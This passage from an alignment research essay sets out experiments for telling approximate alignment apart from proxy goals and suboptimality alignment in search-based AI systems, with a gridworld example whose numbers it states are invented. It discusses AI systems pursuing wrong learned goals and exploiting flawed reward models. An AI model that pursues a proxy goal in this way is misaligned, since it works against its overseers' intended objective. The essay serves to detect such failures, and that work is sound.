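| Approximate alignment | The true score lags because the system favors the same kinds of overrated option | An exact objective removes the lag, and a finer representation of the learned objective shrinks it |
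| Distinct proxy goal | The curve can look the same | The system pursues the proxy where the two goals conflict, and a finer representation doesn't help |
| Suboptimality alignment | Behavior is good until the search finds a harmful strategy | Correcting a false belief can make behavior worse with no extra search |
| Wrong leaf values | Harm usually shrinks as the search looks further ahead | Exact leaf values remove the lag |
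| Wrong world model | Harm usually grows as the search looks further ahead | An exact simulator removes the lag |
| Random error | Mistakes differ from run to run | Averaging repeated runs removes most of the error |
| Activations out of range | General ability declines, and often the proxy score too | An equally large push in an unrelated direction does similar harm |
| Faulty measure of the true score | The lag depends on the measure | A second, independent measure doesn't show the lag |

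An exact world model helps distinguish two of these explanations. If a planner fails because it mispredicts the results of its actions, an exact model should improve its behavior. But the suboptimality-aligned cleaning robot, which cleans only because it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, would stop cleaning if it had an exact model.

Suboptimality alignment is harder to recognize if the system hasn't yet found a harmful strategy. The true score might drop suddenly when it finds one, but an approximately aligned system's score might also drop suddenly when its search first reaches a rare option that the learned objective scores too highly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* also found sudden drops when more capable agents pursued a fixed, wrong reward. A better test is to score many strategies directly with the learned objective, including ones that a weak search never finds. If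 the scores are badly wrong for whole classes of strategies, the learned objective isn't approximately the same function as the training objective.

A faulty world model can make an agent look as if it has a faulty goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text grids. They trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's activations, a map of where it seemed to place itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal. Still, the result suggests that many of the mistakes came from a wrong map rather than a wrong goal.

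Errors in the measurement of the true score come in two forms. A biased judge can create a lag that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Random noise leaves the average gap unchanged but makes the scorer's errors look more variable than they are. Afrin and Shihab prove that if experimenters compare several scorers with one noisy measure, the noise looks exactly like an error that all the scorers share. Two measures with independent noise solve this problem. If a scorer's error is e and the measures' errors are η₁ and η₂, all averaging zero and independent of one another, then

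$$\mathbb{E}[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)] = \mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

The two measures need to work differently, as an exact checker and a human judge do, because two similar language models could easily make the same mistakes.

### Replacing one part at a time

The most informative intervention replaces the learned objective with the exact one and leaves the search unchanged. It also needs to replace any leaf values that came from the learned objective, since they would otherwise carry its errors into the search. If the loss then disappears, errors in the learned objective caused it.

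Experimenters can also replace the other parts while keeping the learned objective. He et al. nearly did this when they replaced MuZero's learned model with the real game, but the change also replaced its predicted rewards. A full experiment would try every combination of learned and exact parts, because one fault can hide another. If an agent's world model is so poor that its plans rarely work, replacing a flawed learned objective with an exact one will hardly improve its results.

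A network that does its own searching may not separate cleanly into values and search. The values inside the Sokoban network ignore route length, but its search tends to find short routes first. If experimenters added the missing per-step penalty to those values, the network might count route length twice, so worse play after the change wouldn't show that the original values were right.

As a control, experimenters can let the system generate candidates as usual at each search budget, then pick one at random. If the average true score of these random picks also falls as the budget grows, larger searches are producing worse candidates, so a preference for overrated candidates can't fully explain the decline.

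Running one network repeatedly separates its consistent errors from its random ones, as in the bias and variance test. Training new networks with different random seeds shows which errors recur across networks. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Within each combination, the models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when judging summaries and chatbot replies, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best.

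Other errors recurred regardless of the seed. Eisenstein and colleagues show a wordy reply that all the reward models in a group rated highly even though it didn't answer the question. Averaging several models reduced the harm from optimization but didn't eliminate it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, in theory, averaging removes independent errors but not errors that the scorers share.

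Repeating the training shows how consistent an error is, but not what caused it. A recurring error may come from limited capacity, but it may also arise because the training data encouraged the same proxy in each network. Errors that don't recur aren't necessarily due to chance, because identical networks may use limited capacity in different ways.

### Representing the objective more finely

In approximate alignment, the learned objective is wrong only because the network can't represent the training objective precisely enough, so more capacity should bring the two closer together. More capacity wouldn't have this effect in proxy alignment, where the network has learned a different objective and would just represent that one more precisely.

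Let S_c(B) be the loss when the part of the network that represents the objective has capacity c. With enough data and successful training, approximate alignment predicts

$$S_c(B) \to 0 \quad \text{as } c \to \infty$$

for every search budget, while proxy alignment predicts that the loss levels off above zero at budgets where the proxy does harm. Experimenters would train networks with different values of c and vary the search budget of each. Only the representation of the objective should grow. In a larger network overall, the search and the world model might improve too, and the result would be hard to interpret.

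This is probably the best available test for telling the two apart, and it doesn't require guessing what the proxy is. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger scorers reached higher true scores, which fits the prediction. But a smooth decline is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation error.

Training doesn't necessarily produce approximate alignment, because a network may leave out part of the objective altogether. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained small networks to compress 10,000 features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. All features were equally common and equally important, and about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features well and the rest hardly at all. As width increased, the average error fell slowly until the networks could represent every feature, and then roughly in proportion to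 1/width.

Researchers who test networks below that critical width might therefore find little improvement and wrongly attribute this to a proxy goal. A missing feature can also look like a proxy goal. For example, a diamond collector that can't represent chemical composition might value everything that glitters like a diamond. Since the features were interchangeable, chance presumably determined which ones each network left out, so representation errors could differ between seeds.

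A smooth decline is not sufficient either, because reliance on a proxy can also change with model size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that larger image classifiers could be more accurate on average but less accurate on the minority of cases where a misleading correlation failed. That pattern would point away from representation error. A proxy that fades with size is harder to distinguish from representation error. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collects trends of both kinds, including two from Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images and text. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the rate of language shortcuts (roughly, relying on the words instead of the image) fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while the rate of visual sycophancy (going along with the user about an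 image) rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

A second test is to change the training data while holding capacity fixed. If the new data include many cases where a suspected proxy conflicts with the intended goal, a proxy-aligned network should stop relying on the proxy. A network that lacks the capacity to represent the goal should improve much less. It might still improve somewhat, because Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks tend to represent the most frequent features, so new data can change which part of the goal the network leaves out. The case for approximate alignment is strongest if extra capacity removes the loss but the new data don't.

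### A worked gridworld design

Experimenters could run all of these tests in a gridworld. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes a suitable design. The network learns a reward map, which assigns a number to each square. A planning module then repeatedly spreads value from each square to its neighbors. The number of repetitions is the search budget. Experimenters can change it without changing the weights, and they can also replace the reward map. The search is built in, but the network can learn the reward map from training on the behavior the map produces, as it would learn an objective.

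The numbers in this example are invented. An agent starts in the middle of a 15-by-15 grid containing 36 pieces of fruit. It makes one plan, walks to a piece of fruit and eats it. There is no penalty for moving and no discounting. Ripeness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fruit's value equals its ripeness up to 0.98, but riper fruit has spoiled and is worth nothing. Training used four planning steps, which put about three pieces of fruit within reach.

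The experimenters find that the trained network's reward map gives every fruit a value equal to its ripeness, including the spoiled ones. They then vary the number of planning steps:

| Planning steps | Fruit within reach | Proxy score | True score | True score with exact reward map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
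| 16 | 36 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

The flaw causes a loss of only 0.04 at the training budget. At 16 steps the loss is 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.48 a random pick would average at every budget. Using the exact reward map removes the loss, so the agent's knowledge of the grid isn't the cause. These results match the signature of approximate alignment.

Two explanations fit the table equally well. The network may be approximately aligned, estimating ripeness from color but with too few channels in its reward map to represent the sudden loss of value at 0.98. Or it may be proxy aligned, with size as its learned goal. Size matched value exactly in the training grids, where spoiled fruit had always shriveled, but it matches ripeness instead in the test grids, where spoiled fruit keeps its full size.

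To separate the explanations, the experimenters train new networks on the original grids with more channels for the reward map, then test each with 16 planning steps. Three patterns are possible, assuming in the first that each doubling of the channels halves the share of fruit that the network overrates:

| Channels | True score: color, improving gradually | True score: color, spoilage missing below 4 channels | True score: size |
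| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

An experimenter who stopped at two channels couldn't tell the last two columns apart. Anyone who suspected that a network was relying on size could check by shrinking the spoiled fruit in the test grids. With 16 planning steps, the size network's true score would rise to 0.95, while the original color network's would stay at 0.46. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar check on trained agents. It first confirms that the agents perform well where the intended goal and a proxy agree, then measures how well they pursue the proxy where the two conflict.

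Real networks would probably give messier results. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in 8-by-8 mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, most of which they had never trained on. Assigning each object a single score was enough to predict which one the agents chose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents weighed both color and shape, though usually shape more. A fruit-eating network might likewise value both color and size, and its results would fall between the columns.

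Adding channels could also change the mixture. A wider network might switch from color to size, because size fits the training grids perfectly. Its true score would then stay low even though the narrow network's problem had been representation error. The experimenters should therefore combine the capacity test with the shriveled-fruit test. They should also train every network from scratch, since Brown and Young found that preferences learned in an early stage of training can persist after later stages.

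### Why a flat curve does not clear a system

The learned objective may still be wrong even if the true score keeps pace with the proxy score at every budget tested. The test inputs may contain no overrated options, or the budgets may be too small to find them. An experimenter who stopped the gridworld sweep at four planning steps would have seen a rising true score and a gap of only 0.06 between the two scores.

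Extra computation may also do little to strengthen the search. Taufeeque and colleagues found that extra thinking time helped the Sokoban network more on levels with longer solutions. On easy levels, the network may already have found its preferred plan, so a flat curve on those levels would be weak evidence about its objective.

A curve can also be flat because the leaf values already include the error at the lowest budget, or because a biased judge hides the gap. Before treating a flat curve as reassuring, experimenters should plant a known error in the objective and check that their test detects it.

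### When nobody can find the learned objective

In most neural networks, nobody knows whether there is a learned objective or where it is. Experimenters can still measure the true score at different budgets, but they can't calculate the gap or replace the objective. Observing behavior is a poor substitute for finding the objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that values pressing the button would behave the same there as one that values light.

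Brown and Young fitted scores to their agents' choices. Scores like these summarize what a system tends to choose, but those choices depend on its search and world model as well as its learned objective. The scores could therefore change with the search budget even if the learned objective didn't.

Reading an objective from a network's activations can also mislead, because information that predicts the network's actions may not cause them. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map from single layers of GPT-OSS-20B, but their interventions on single layers didn't change its behavior. They say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the agent in 53.2% of attempts by editing the channels that represent its movements. Edits based on an earlier statistical readout of the same movements worked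 20.7% of the time.

Even in that network, the apparent objective is mixed up with the search. The mechanism that chooses between routes is biased toward certain directions, so the network can choose a route for reasons other than its value. In larger networks, which researchers understand much less well, a true score that falls as search increases is still a reason for concern. But without knowing the learned objective, researchers can't tell whether the system is getting better at pursuing a wrong goal or worse at pursuing the right one.
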